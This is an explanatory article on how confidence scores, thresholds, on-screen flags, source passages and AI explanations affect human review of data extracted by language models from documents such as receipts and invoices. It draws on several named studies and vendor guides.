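Errors cluster within documents. A faded receipt can spoil a dozen fields, so twelve fields from one receipt carry less information than twelve fields from twelve receipts. The *design effect* measures this loss, and dividing the number of fields by it gives the equivalent number of independent fields. Gurram's estimates ranged from 1.84 to 2.45 across three collections of documents, so 2,000 labelled fields were only as informative as about 800 to 1,100 independent ones. On a smaller set of 6,901 receipt fields, selective risk averaged 10.5%, slightly above the 10% target, but it varied a lot between splits and exceeded the target in half of them.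 When Gurram applied the rule separately to many small groups of fields, selective risk averaged 12.2% and exceeded the target in 78% of the splits.

Using the same fields to train the score and set the threshold caused a bigger problem. Gurram trained a flexible scoring program, made of decision trees, that can partly memorise its training fields. Its scores then separate right values from wrong ones better on those fields than on new receipts, so the threshold is set too low. Coverage was high at 41.6%, but selective risk averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of the splits. A simpler formula with one weight for each of five signals could memorise very little, and its risk was only 10.5%. A developer using the simpler formula could therefore miss the problem until switching to a more powerful scoring program.

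Tied scores had the opposite effect and left almost nothing for the software to accept. A software fault had set the only finely graded signal to zero for every field, which cut the number of different scores from 1,702 to 257. Near the top of the ranking, 221 fields shared one score and 183 shared another, and a threshold has to accept all the fields in a tie or none. The smallest set the software could accept contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so it could not meet the 10% target. Under a strict version of the rule, coverage fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero in undamaged data, which produced the same fall. Any coarse score, including agreement across five runs, has this weakness.

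### What a guarantee costs

Gurram divided the labelled receipts again, training the score on one part and setting the threshold on the other, so that the two did not share data. On the full set of 13,859 fields, this gave a coverage of 31.8% and an average selective risk of 9.6%, which is within the 10% target. But the risk still exceeded the target in 47.5% of the 40 splits. An organisation sets its threshold from only one sample of documents, so it would have had an almost even chance of exceeding its target.

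The invented example shows why this happens. Nine errors among 199 accepted fields satisfied the add-one rule for a 5% target. But if the true error rate were exactly 5%, a random sample of 199 fields would contain nine or fewer errors about 46% of the time. Nine errors are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%. To be 90% confident of that, the organisation could find no more than five errors.

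Gurram's stricter procedures use tests of this kind and adjust for trying several thresholds. The table shows results for a target of 10%. The first row uses the decision-tree score. The other rows use the simpler formula, with fields sorted into three groups by how clearly the value matched a place on the receipt and a separate threshold for each group.

| What the procedure controls | Coverage | Average selective risk | Splits above 10% |
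|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, decision-tree score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Average risk, simpler score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Risk with 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Risk with 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Only the last row rests on an assumption that suits receipts, and its guarantee covers just 6% of the fields. In 19 of the 40 splits, no threshold qualified and the software accepted nothing. The 2.0% average error rate includes those splits as zeros, and without them it was 3.8%. The guarantee also applies to the average error rate per document, which gives a receipt with two accepted fields as much weight as one with twenty. When Gurram used fully separate documents to train the score and set the threshold, coverage dropped to 0.6%. Gurram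 describes developing more powerful document-level methods as an open problem.

A guarantee reduces coverage less when the extraction is better. On a collection of scanned forms where claude-sonnet-5 got 67.6% of the fields right, coverage was 49.1% with the add-one rule and 28.0% with a 90% guarantee that treated fields as independent.

The data extracted from the receipts may also have been more accurate than the automatic labels suggested. Three people independently judged 149 of the accepted fields and found 2 errors, a rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2–4.8%). The automatic labels had put selective risk at about 9.7%. Gurram attributes the difference to the automatic labels being too strict, since 21% of the supposed errors on these receipts were correct. But removing 21% of the errors would lower the rate only from 9.7% to about 7.7%. Perhaps the labels were wrong more often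 among accepted fields, because a correct value in an unexpected format can still earn a high score. If the audit is representative, the thresholds were far stricter than necessary, and reviewers would have spent much of their time on fields that the software could safely have accepted.

### How much review is unavoidable

Even a perfect score can't make every target achievable without human work. If a model gets 51% of its values wrong and the target is 10%, people have to remove a lot of errors before the rest are good enough to accept. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

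share that people must review ≥ (error rate − target) / (1 − target).

The formula assumes the best possible case, in which reviewers see only wrong values. If they review a share r of all fields, the remaining errors are the error rate minus r, and the accepted fields are 1 − r. Setting the ratio of remaining errors to accepted fields equal to the target and solving for r gives the minimum share to review. For Gurram's receipts, that minimum is (0.51 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 46%, so coverage could not have exceeded about 54%. The decision-tree score reached 31.8%. A better score could narrow that gap, but exceeding 54% would require better extraction or a looser target.

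Some systems come close to the limit. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Singaporean bank OCBC, describes a score that combines checks on legibility, the position of the value on the page and agreement with a second model. The table shows how many fields this score could clear when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did the extraction. The last column shows the highest possible coverage according to Kotte's formula.

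| Documents | Values correct | Coverage at 5% target | Coverage at 10% target | Coverage at 20% target | Limit at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 53.8% | 21.4% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 59.8% |
| Synthetic invoices | 63.9% | 66.6% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Advertising order forms | 63.7% | 35.9% | 66.9% | 79.7% | 70.8% |

The score was almost perfect on the synthetic invoices, which follow clean, regular templates. Tightening the target from 20% to 5% reduced coverage by only 13 percentage points on those invoices, but by 40 points on the real ones. The system also compares each page with similar past layouts, which helps a bank that receives the same forms every day but helps little with a form it has never seen.

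The model's stated confidence was almost useless for this purpose. At a 10% error target, it cleared 0.1% of the fields on real invoices, 7.0% on synthetic invoices and 0.1% on order forms. Jin and colleagues note that these ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale. If more than 10% of the values with the highest rating are wrong, no threshold can meet the target.

When the team also ran Qwen3.6-27B and kept whichever value scored higher, coverage on the real invoices rose to 49.4% at the same target. Part of the gain comes from better extraction, because the second model sometimes supplies a correct value where the first was wrong.

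### An accuracy figure from simulated reviewers

Selective risk covers only the fields that nobody checks. The accuracy of the final dataset also depends on how well reviewers check the rest, and some studies assume that they make no mistakes. For example, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues reported 98.2% accuracy with 75.2% less human effort than fully manual extraction in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, which they presented in November 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. No reviewers took part in the study. The researchers replayed finished extraction tasks with known answers and assumed that a person would correct every error in a field sent for checking.

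Their software can accept a value, send it to a person for checking, or hide it so that the person enters the value from scratch. They used development data to set a threshold for each type of field, based on the raw confidence of a model that the abstract does not name and aiming for 95% accuracy. They then tested the thresholds once on 272 other fields. The software accepted 116 fields (42.6%), and 95.7% of those were correct. It sent 154 for checking and hid 2.

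Five of the 116 accepted values were wrong, an accuracy of 95.7%. The headline figure of 98.2% is based on the same five errors in all 272 fields, so it counts the other 156 fields as correct. Because the accepted group is small, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

The effort figure also depends on assumptions, which count entering a value by hand as 1 unit of effort, checking a correct value as 0.25, and checking and correcting a wrong one as 1.25. The reported average of 0.248 units per field implies that about 27 of the 154 values sent for checking were wrong. If real reviewers had missed a fifth of those errors, final accuracy would have been about 96%.

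Most of the saving doesn't depend on the confidence scores. Under the same assumptions, checking every field would have cut effort by about 63%, because checking a correct value takes a quarter of the effort of entering it. Accepting the 116 fields unseen raised the saving to 75.2% but let the five errors through. The study is good evidence that confidence thresholds can reduce the number of fields people need to check. In this case, they took about a third less effort than checking every field. The study doesn't measure how accurate the data would be after real people checked them.

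### When the documents or the model change

A threshold meets its target only while new documents resemble the labelled ones. Suppose that 2% of the accepted values from printed invoices are wrong, and 12% from phone photographs. If photographs supply 20% of the accepted fields, the selective risk is 4%. If their share grows to 50%, the risk rises to 7%, even though the software and the threshold have not changed. The scores can also become less accurate on unfamiliar documents, as happened when Harikrishnan and colleagues applied their scores to new types of form.

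Kotte tested thresholds on new datasets without refitting them. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. The tasks were recognising names in text and answering questions, not document extraction, and the models got at least 40% of the answers wrong on the new datasets. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as results came in also missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests. Another method met the target every time by withholding any output it could not certify, but it needed the right answer for every output, including those it withheld.

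An organisation that reviews only low-scoring fields will know how often reviewers corrected something, but not how many errors got through above the threshold. To find out, it also has to check a random sample of accepted fields. Jin and colleagues point out that financial institutions already have to do sample checks, including on values the software approved, and that they can use the results to refit the threshold.

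A new model needs a new threshold even if the documents stay the same, because its scores mean something different. Gurram ran two other models on receipts from the same collection. One of them, claude-haiku-4-5, stated its confidence using only 13 different values, which had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.845 for claude-sonnet-5. After Gurram refitted the score and the threshold, average selective risk was within the target for both models, at 9.3% for claude-haiku-4-5 and 9.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. But coverage was only 16.7% and 14.9%, about half the 32.6% that the same procedure achieved with claude-sonnet-5, so reviewers would have had to check about 84% of the fields instead of 67%.

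Hyperscience's software can refit its thresholds every night from recent checks. This lets it follow gradual changes in the documents, but a batch of careless checks can also move the thresholds in the wrong direction, so customers can return to an earlier version. After an upgrade to the underlying model, the software can run the new model on stored images of old fields and compare the results with the values people recorded. If the customer has deleted the images, for example to comply with a privacy policy, this comparison is impossible. The customer may then have to collect thousands of new checked records, and the software goes back to the fixed threshold until there are enough.

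## How scores and flags are shown on screen

Suppose a threshold has sent the stationery supplier's invoice to a reviewer. Because of the crease, the extraction model misread the balance of 380.00 as 330.00, a value with a confidence score of 0.80. The reviewer sees the extracted values beside the scanned page. Depending on the product, the 0.80 might appear as a percentage, a word, a colour, a written warning or a missing tick, or the reviewer might get an empty box to fill in. Each format omits some information. Experiments with AI-written answers suggest that the format affects how people check AI output, though not always for the better.

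### Percentages, bands and colours

Showing a confidence score as a percentage keeps the most detail. ServiceNow's *Confidence scores* describes a document tool that shows a percentage beside each value the software suggests, so a reviewer with little time can start with the lowest. But a reviewer may read 80% as a four-in-five chance that the value is correct, which is true only if the score is calibrated. Nutrient's *Citations and confidence*, a guide for developers adding extraction to their own software, says the company's score is uncalibrated and tells them not to present it to users as a percentage.

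Reviewers also need to know what counts as a low score for each field. The sample software in Amazon Web Services' *Assessment Feature* displays each score next to the field's threshold. In one example, a net pay figure with 92% confidence appears in red because its threshold is 95%, while a date with 85% confidence appears in green because its threshold is 70%.

A reviewer can't tell from a single confidence score whether to look for a misread character or a value in the wrong field. UiPath's *Compact Validation Station* shows separate OCR and extraction scores for each field, but only when the reviewer hovers over a coloured circle. If an invoice is creased, for example, a low OCR score would suggest that the crease made the text hard to read.

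Other products sort the scores into bands. Box labels a score of 0.90 or more "high" and recommends accepting the value. It labels a score from 0.70 to 0.89 "medium" and recommends verifying the value, and labels anything lower "low" and recommends reviewing it. Reducto's *Response format* describes a summary with only two labels, high and low, separated by an internal cut-off.

A confidence band is quick to read and can come with an instruction. But it makes scores of 0.71 and 0.89 look the same, so the reviewer cannot start with the least certain value in the band. The vendor's cut-offs also may not suit the task. Box notes that a score of 0.70 can be acceptable for tagging documents in a library but not for extracting financial data from an invoice.

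Colours usually represent score bands too, but vendors set different cut-offs. On UiPath's screen, red means below 50%, yellow 50% to 85%, light green 86% to 99% and full green 100%. ServiceNow's green starts at 76%, so a score of 80% is green there but yellow in UiPath. Rossum uses a grey tick for values that its software has validated and no tick for those that a person still needs to check.

| Product | What the reviewer sees for a score of 0.80 |
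|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Green |
| UiPath | Yellow |
| Box | "Medium", if the customer's own screen displays the label |
| Rossum | A grey tick with a threshold of 0.8, but not with one of 97.5% unless another check validates the value |
| AWS | Green or red, depending on the field's threshold, or black if it has none |

Fixed colours can also mislead within a single product, because scores from different models fall in different parts of the scale. UiPath says some models almost always return scores between 0.9 and 1. With such a model, nearly every field would be light green, including most of the wrong ones. UiPath also gives a table the score of its lowest cell, so a table with one doubtful cell can look the same as a table with fifty.

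Some marks mix the software's confidence with the reviewer's actions. Rossum's software gives a field a green mark and counts it as validated by the user once the reviewer leaves it. The mark shows that someone visited the field, but not that they compared the value with the page.

The grey tick also doesn't show whether the value got a high score or passed one of the software's other checks. The reviewer has to open the field's details to find out.

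### Marks on characters and words

Reviewers can use colour to find the fields they need to check and the doubtful characters within them. IBM's *Confidence levels* describes an older system, Datacap, that rates every character from 1 to 10 and normally treats anything below 10 as doubtful. The web version turns the field yellow and the doubtful characters red. ABBYY, another vendor, shows a confidence number next to each character in a field that the software may have misread.

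These marks work well for the creased invoice. The reviewer would see 330.00 with the second 3 in red, look at that digit on the page and probably see that it is an 8. But a clearly printed 480.00 in the wrong field would have no marks.

Researchers have developed similar highlighting for longer AI-written text. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages and warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The risk is greatest with errors that a model repeats consistently, because they can get the lowest uncertainty ratings. *SpanUQ* recommends avoiding any design that implies the unmarked text has been verified. A form with a few red fields among many plain ones could also suggest that the plain fields have been checked, and ticks on those fields would explicitly mark them as checked.

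### Written reasons

A score can come with a written note describing the suspected problem. Extend's *Review Agent* describes a screen where the score from the company's AI checker comes with short notes, such as a warning that a currency symbol is ambiguous. Reviewers hover over the score to see the notes. Red notes mark severe problems, yellow notes mark problems that may be important, and grey notes are mostly informational.

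Showing the reason for a flag is most useful when colour alone wouldn't make the error clear. If 480.00 appeared in yellow with no reason given, a reviewer might find 480.00 printed clearly on the page and accept it. With a note that the invoice also lists a balance due of 380.00, the reviewer would know to compare the two amounts.

The notes that explain flags and scores come from different kinds of check. ABBYY's software can calculate whether the amounts on a form add up and display an error message below the form if they don't. In the AWS software, a language model writes a reason along with the score, for example that a bank routing number is visible but slightly blurred. A model can write a convincing reason for a wrong score, so the reviewer still has to look at the page.

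Written reasons also take time to read, and vendors limit how many the reviewer sees. Extend hides issues it classes as minor, which it describes as usually precautionary, unless the reviewer chooses to show them. It also gives them less weight in the score. Hiding them keeps the screen clear, but reviewers can easily miss a real error among them.

### Showing only the doubtful fields

A queue shows the reviewer only the uncertain fields. Hyperscience's *Transcription* describes a system in which a person reads each field that scores below its threshold and types in the text they see on the page. According to Hyperscience's *Transcription Settings*, the software leaves the box empty by default instead of filling in its best guess. The person with the creased invoice would therefore read the amount without first seeing 330.00. This takes more typing, but the software's mistake can't influence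 the reading. The person is also extracting the text afresh rather than verifying the software's output.

Hyperscience shows the whole table even if only one cell is doubtful, and puts a blue border around each doubtful cell. An empty cell can also have a border if the software may have missed something there. This is one of the few displays that draw attention to possible omissions. By default, every table with blank cells goes to a person, but customers can turn this off to save time.

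Other products help the reviewer find the values that most need checking. UiPath and AWS have filters for low-confidence fields. ABBYY's software takes the reviewer through possible misreadings, then broken rules, and collapses any table with neither. Elicit's *High Accuracy Columns*, a guide to software that extracts data from research papers, describes a tick for answers with a model certainty of at least 90% and a flag for low-confidence ones, so that users can decide which to check first.

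All these methods save time by hiding fields, so the reviewer loses context. Someone who sees the whole invoice might notice that the amount owed equals the total even though the customer has paid a deposit. But if that amount, 480.00, has a score of 0.98, it never enters the queue, and the person who types in a doubtful date has no reason to look at it.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

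The product guides explain what each display contains but don't measure which one helps reviewers catch the most errors. Researchers have compared displays in other tasks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment on wording by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024). People relied less on wrong AI answers when they began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." had a weaker effect.

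In *Generation probabilities are not enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of highlighting AI-written code. One marked tokens to which the model assigned a low probability, and the other marked code that a programmer was likely to edit. They concluded that the first method was insufficient. A low-probability token may just be one of several correct ways to write something, so marking it can send a reviewer to a value that needs no correction.

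Villavicencio and colleagues compared different levels of detail. Their analysis covered 192 people in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree and none with a medical job. Each person judged AI answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of which GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly and four wrongly. Before deciding, they could follow links in the answer or search the web. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but each group of 48 people saw a different display:

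- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing the model's own rating of its uncertainty.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty rating from the model.
- **Words:** red shading behind words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. People could set a cut-off to hide the paler shading.

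The table gives the estimated results. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
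| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words to show uncertainty raised people's odds of agreeing with the AI to 1.62 times those of people who saw no uncertainty. But agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people's answers did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people. In an answer with a few red words, most of the text has little or no shading and may look safe. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it visual noise.

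The diagram of reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw the diagram clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have examined the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because a later breakdown in the paper gives much lower click rates for the diagram group, 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

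A single bar for the whole answer had the mildest effect. Like the diagram, it slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it did not significantly change agreement or outside checking. No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences. The word shading was based on token probabilities and the other two displays on the model's own ratings, and a diagram looks very different from a bar or shaded text. The researchers argue that displays in real products would differ in the same ways, and they checked that the displays did not obviously contradict one another. They did not select answers for which the uncertainty estimates were accurate, and language models tend to be overconfident, so more accurate scores might have helped people more.

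### Ranked warnings with reasons

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a display designed to help readers choose which doubtful passages to check when they have little time. U-Lens marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages in AI-written text, as well as statements that seem to conflict, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do next, such as searching a source or asking another model.

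Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The model Qwen3-8B wrote the texts, which were biographies and explanations of events or scientific topics. Participants had to prepare each text for a teammate but could check only five items.

| Result | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
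| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements on the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. Participants also found the work less mentally demanding and less frustrating with U-Lens.

Both displays used the same formula to score sentences. The simpler one reduced the scores to three labels, and participants said it often marked too many sentences, which left them to decide where to start. This is a drawback of confidence bands, which hid the software's finer ranking from readers. But U-Lens also added explanations, advice and smaller targets, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

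With U-Lens, people used nearly all of their five checks on items that did contain an error, but they judged only 72.5% of the checked items correctly. They must therefore have misjudged about a quarter of the errors they checked, even after the software had pointed them out. A good display may reduce the number of unchecked errors more than it reduces the miss rate.

Some participants also paid less attention to the rest of the text. Six of the 18 worried that following the marks would fragment their reading or lead them to overlook other content, and one said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. Mei and colleagues measured how people used their five checks but not how many errors remained elsewhere in the text. Eight participants thought the explanations were too long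 or repetitive.

### From written answers to separate fields

A direct test of extraction displays would give reviewers the same documents, values and errors, and vary only how the scores appear. None of these experiments did that, so their results are indirect evidence about extraction displays.

The lack of improvement in accuracy may not carry over to invoices. A person without medical training can search the web for a long time and still misunderstand the answer. One participant in the medical experiment described searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the questions right. An invoice reviewer has the correct value on the page, so a mark that directs them to the right line is much more likely to lead to a correction. Fields in a clinical trial report are closer to the medical questions, because the reviewer may have to decide which of several patient groups the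 schema means.

The three levels of detail only roughly match the parts of a form. A bar for the whole answer resembles a single score for a document. Shaded words are somewhat like coloured characters and coloured fields, which also leave most of the screen unmarked. The diagram of reasoning steps has no close equivalent, because one field on an invoice, such as the number, isn't a reason for another, such as the date. The diagram's effect on outside checking is still a reason for caution with written explanations, because a reviewer could read them instead of the document. Reviewers may be less tempted to do this with a form, where they can check the source at a glance instead of searching the web.

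The share of errors was also unusually high. Half of the AI's medical answers were wrong, and many participants said they already distrusted AI. In many extraction jobs, most values are right, and a reviewer sees hundreds of them instead of eight. The six-point rise in agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much coloured fields would change a reviewer's behaviour, or even whether they would lead the reviewer to accept more values.

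The U-Lens task was more like reviewing a form, because it had many separate items and too little time to check them all. If a reviewer can check 20 of 200 fields and the software has coloured 80 yellow, a list sorted with the lowest scores first would probably help more than the colour. The misread 330.00, with its score of 0.80, might be near the top of that list. The 480.00, with its score of 0.98, would be near the bottom, and the reviewer would probably run out of time before reaching it.

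## Source passages and explanations beside the extracted value

A coloured field or a low score can show a reviewer which value to check, but the reviewer still needs something to check it against. The software may offer the whole document, a box drawn on the page, a few passages from a search, a quotation the model selected or an explanation it wrote. Shorter material is faster to check, but the software then determines what the reviewer reads. In an experiment on extracted data, people who read an AI explanation accepted wrong answers more than twice as often as people who read the full document.

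### The document and the box

The full document is the safest thing to check against because nothing is missing from it, but it is slow to read and doesn't prevent every mistake. Someone who searches the stationery invoice for the wrong balance, 480.00, will find it printed on the line for the total.

Grounding links an extracted value to the content in the document that supports it, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for it. Filcik gives the example of Microsoft's software doing this for an invoice total of $14,228.02. An auditor can also use the link later to trace a business record back to the page.

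Software that draws the box by searching the OCR text has to choose between matches when a value appears several times. The box-drawing model that Harikrishnan and colleagues used avoids this search, but its task was only to find where each value came from, not to check whether it was right for the field. On the stationery invoice, the incorrectly extracted 480.00 would probably still get a box around the printed 480.00.

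A box can also be in the wrong place. Researchers usually score it by its overlap with the correct box:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size that sits half a line too low scores about 0.33, so a usable box can still score fairly low. Even so, the results in *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from document images, were poor. The highest average overlap for any model was 14.4%, and the highest rate of finding the right page was 84.3%. Models that extracted the right text often failed to locate it. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in answers to questions about documents, and built a separate program to predict the boxes.

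Special training helps, but less on unfamiliar documents. After training, the model Harikrishnan and colleagues used put the box in the right place for 85.2% of fields on familiar documents, but only 58.6% and 69.9% on two new types of form. Microsoft says its latest method improved the accuracy of its links by up to 3%, but doesn't give the accuracy itself.

The size of the box matters too. *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating evidence in documents, instructs models to box the entire table if the evidence is part of one. A correct box can therefore leave the reviewer with forty numbers to choose from. *ParseBench* (2026), which tests software that converts documents into text, rejects very large, loose boxes in its scoring. But a very tight box can draw attention away from the context, such as the word "total" beside 480.00 on an invoice and the deposit on the next line. The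 most useful box on an invoice would probably include the label and the neighbouring lines.

### Passages and quotations

A passage gives the reviewer more context than a box. A program can find one by splitting the document into paragraphs and ranking them against a query made from the field's name and the extracted value. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores a paragraph higher if it shares more words with the query, and rare words count for more. The paragraphs are real text from the document, but the relevant one may use different words and rank too low to appear. A wrong value also goes into the query, so the search favours paragraphs that mention it.

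Words that a passage shares with the question can mislead readers as well as programs. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), a study of question answering, describes a passage that contained the right answer, 15 teams, but misled many people with its opening words, "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The 30 teams are in two leagues, so a reader who stopped at those words would accept the wrong number.

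The extraction model can also supply a short quotation with each value, but it doesn't always copy accurately, even when the prompt requires an exact quotation. *VetScore* (2026) tested this on answers to veterinary questions. The excerpts matched the source exactly 93% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Many of GPT-5.4's mismatches were harmless cuts marked with an ellipsis, and allowing for these raised its figure to 93%. Of 100 unmatched excerpts, 37 differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases and 19 contained invented text.

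Software can check automatically whether a quotation appears in the document. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used such a check on a very large extraction job, where the model mimo-v2.5 recorded traits of plants and animals from encyclopedia entries. The check rejected 9.46% of the possible values because their quotations were not in the source. The check was evidently imperfect, since a later search found exact matches for only 90.12% of the quotations in the final dataset.

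A quotation can match the source exactly but support a different field from the one being extracted. For example, a sentence giving the percentage of men in a whole trial doesn't answer a question about the treatment group. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers with quotations, therefore scores exactness and support separately. It counts a claim as certified only if it comes with an exact quotation that fully supports it. A program can check whether the quotation is exact, but a person or a model has to read the text to judge whether it supports the claim.

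Wang also audited 100 records, leaving out safety-related traits such as toxicity, and found that the quotation supported the value in all of them. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be nearly 4%. An AI model wrote the encyclopedia entries, so a supporting quotation shows only that the value matches the entry, not that the entry is correct.

### Explanations

A model can also justify the extracted value in its own words. This can be the most helpful format when the evidence is scattered over several pages. It is also the hardest to check automatically, because the sentences don't have to appear anywhere in the document.

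A model's explanation of an extracted value can be wrong even when the value is real. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to extract legal citations from court judgments, along with the judge's reason for citing each source. After a filter removed made-up citations, human annotators found that about 80% of the model's stated reasons matched the judge's actual use of the citation.

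In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that language models' explanations typically give evidence in favour of their answers, which need not reflect how the models arrived at them. For example, a model asked to justify 480.00 could truthfully write that the figure appears at the bottom of the invoice and equals the subtotal plus tax, even if it used neither fact to find the value.

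### Three kinds of support for the same answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared a full document, retrieved passages and AI explanations in a data-extraction task. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States and randomly assigned 54 to each format. Each participant checked 15 extracted answers, five from each of three news articles about research on threatened animals. The fields were the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

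The model GPT-OSS:20B extracted the 15 answers, all of which were correct. To get errors, the researchers told it to produce plausible but incorrect answers, then edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the incorrect location was Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong.

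One group could open and search the full article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the field and the answer, and a third saw an explanation from GPT-OSS:20B. Neither of these groups could open the article. Each person marked every answer as correct or incorrect.

| Result | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
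| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

For answers that people judged correctly, explanations cut the time by 45% and passages cut it by 28%. Both made the work feel easier. The differences in accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant, so on these figures alone, explanations look like the best choice.

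People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, but only about 70% were right, so they must have accepted some wrong ones.

### How many wrong answers people accepted

The accuracy and acceptance figures together are enough to work out how people treated the wrong answers. Assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted, and w the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then

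acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and gives

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, w is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The table gives the results for all three groups and the number of mistakes each would make on 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong.

| Derived result | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
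|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| All mistakes, per 100 answers | 14 | 17 | 19 |

These percentages are calculated from the published averages, not reported by Irons and colleagues, and they would shift a little if the share of wrong answers was not exactly 30%. They agree with the researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers, in which people given explanations detected significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

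Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference because it combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. People with explanations rejected hardly any right answers, which made up for many of the wrong ones they accepted. But if a reviewer rejects a right value, someone has to look at it again, whereas a wrong value the reviewer accepts goes into the dataset. Of the answers people accepted, about 11% were wrong with the full document, 9% with passages and 21% with explanations.

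Overall accuracy becomes even less informative when errors are rarer. If the same rates applied to 1,000 fields, 50 of them wrong, reviewers with explanations would miss 30 errors and judge 95% of the fields correctly. Reviewers with passages would miss 10 errors but judge 84% correctly, because they would reject about 150 right values. Someone who accepted every value would also score 95%. Real reviewers might behave differently when errors are scarce, but this example shows why a study of verification should report the miss rate separately.

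*HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model highlights the facts it used, both in the question and in its answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. With highlights, they took an average of 47 seconds instead of 62 and accepted 84% of right answers instead of 79%. But they caught 55% of wrong answers, down from 72% without highlights. The paper estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because most AI answers are right. Even if so, a reviewer's main job is to find the wrong answers, which the students did less well with highlights.

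### Short facts and longer summaries

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers with *synthesised* ones. The simple answers were the location and the technology, which a reader can usually confirm from one sentence. The synthesised answers were the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions, which are lists or summaries that may draw on several parts of the article.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesised answers, people with the full document were more accurate than people with explanations or passages, though only the difference from the explanation group was significant. The explanation group accepted far more synthesised answers than the other groups, and the passage group accepted fewer than the document group.

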